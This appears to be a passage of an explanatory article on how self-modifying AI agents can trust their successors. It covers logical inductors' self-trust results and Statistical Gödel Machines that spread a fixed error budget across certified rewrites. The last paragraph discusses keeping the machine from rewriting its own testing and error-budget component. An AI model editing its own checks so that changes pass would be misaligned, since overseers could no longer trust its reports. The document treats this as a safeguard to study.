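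Demski says he lost interest in the proof-based approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and the probabilistic solutions look less suspicious. He also thinks that maximizing expected value describes agents better than acting only on proofs of safety. He would prove safety properties of the whole system rather than try to prove every action safe. He would also show that these properties persist under reasonable assumptions and check what happens when the assumptions are slightly false. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

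### Trusting one's later conclusions

UDT 1.0's theorem assumes that the agent has sensible expectations about its own reasoning. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that learns such expectations. It assigns a probability to every sentence of a theory such as PA and revises these probabilities each day as a slow theorem prover supplies more proofs. The probabilities act as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if it is true. The program is a logical inductor if no fast trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from its prices.

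A logical inductor's present probability for a sentence comes to match the average of what it expects to believe later, but an agent can meet this condition without trusting its later beliefs. For example, an agent might give a sentence a probability of 50 per cent today, while expecting to learn tomorrow whether it is true and then believe the opposite, and its present probability would still match the average.

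*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states a stronger property. It replaces "if I prove φ, then φ is true" with something like this:

> If I will later give φ a probability above p, then φ now has a probability of at least about p.

The sentence "my later probability for this sentence is below p" shows that this cannot hold exactly, since learning that the later probability is above p would show that the sentence is false. The theorem therefore uses a signal with limited precision. The signal is 0 if the later probability is at or below p, 1 if it is clearly above p, and rises steadily in a narrow band between. Let "truth of φ" be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is not. Then, by the inductor's present estimates:

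> expected value of (truth of φ × signal) ≥ p × expected value of the signal

The inequality is approximate, but any shortfall shrinks toward zero as the days pass. It holds for any sequence of sentences that a fast program can write out, one for each day. The inductor uses the same algorithm throughout and loses no strength, so the number of generations is not limited.

The inductor can even come to trust theories stronger than the one it works with. For any computable function f, an inductor that works with PA becomes almost certain by day n that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer, provided that ZFC is consistent. A program that assumed every theory consistent until it saw a contradiction would do this too, but Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor also learns to recognize inconsistent theories promptly, even when the shortest contradiction is very long.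 It never becomes certain that a theory like PA has no proof of a contradiction of any length, because it keeps some probability for models in which a nonstandard number encodes one.

These results concern the beliefs of a logical inductor, which does not make decisions. Another result is about an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between two actions each day. It assumes that, for some fixed number k, the agent expects as much from "whatever I choose" as from the action it rates highest, even if some other rule had chosen up to k of its past actions. The agent then learns to trust itself over any other rule that a fast program can follow. The expected gain from letting the other rule choose the next k actions shrinks to zero or becomes negative, on a scale that weights late actions as much as early ones.

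The number k is a horizon that moves forward with the agent. On day 1,000 the agent trusts itself for the next k steps, and on day 1,001 it again trusts itself for the next k, so k is never used up. But k has to stay fixed, because the proof extends trust one step at a time and each step relies on approximations that become accurate only in the limit. If k grew every day, the proof would keep needing new approximations, and they might never all be accurate at once. A possible loss of 0.1 per cent per step matters little over ten steps, but over a thousand it could add up to the whole amount at stake.

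More seriously, the other rule cannot depend on the inductor's own future probabilities. In effect, the agent compares itself only with rules whose actions it can work out in advance, so the result does not help it trust a successor as powerful as itself. Demski and colleagues hope to combine logical induction with UDT, but an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They conjecture that extra conditions on those beliefs would give a better theorem.

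### A budget of errors

Wang and colleagues describe coding agents that rewrite themselves. The agents are named after Gödel machines, but they test their changes on benchmarks instead of proving them good. A finite stack of theories therefore doesn't limit how many times they can rewrite themselves, but they also have no guarantee that a change is good.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, offer a guarantee for tests. A rewrite needs a statistical certificate that it improves a specified score. The designer chooses the total risk of ever accepting a change that is no improvement, say 5 per cent, and divides it among all the tests that the machine will ever run. One way is to give test number k this share:

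> 5 per cent ÷ (k × (k+1))

The first test may then have a 2.5 per cent risk of error and the hundredth about 0.0005 per cent. The shares of an endless series of tests add up to exactly 5 per cent. This answers Yudkowsky's worry that a fixed risk at each rewrite would accumulate, provided that each test's risk stays within its share.

The number of rewrites has no limit, but later tests need more evidence. Wu and colleagues give a formula by which about 236,000 comparisons are enough for the first test to have a 90 per cent chance of confirming a one-percentage-point improvement. The millionth test needs about 995,000. Tests of changes that end up being rejected also use up shares.

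Less careful testing can fail quickly. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which a program adjusted its method for a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. When the program kept every change that did better on eight sampled tasks, in 76.5 per cent of runs it accepted at least one change that was not an improvement.

The certificate covers only the chosen score, not everything the machine might do later. The machine is also not allowed to rewrite the part that runs the tests and tracks the error budget. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to that part, because a certificate issued under the old rules does not justify new rules.
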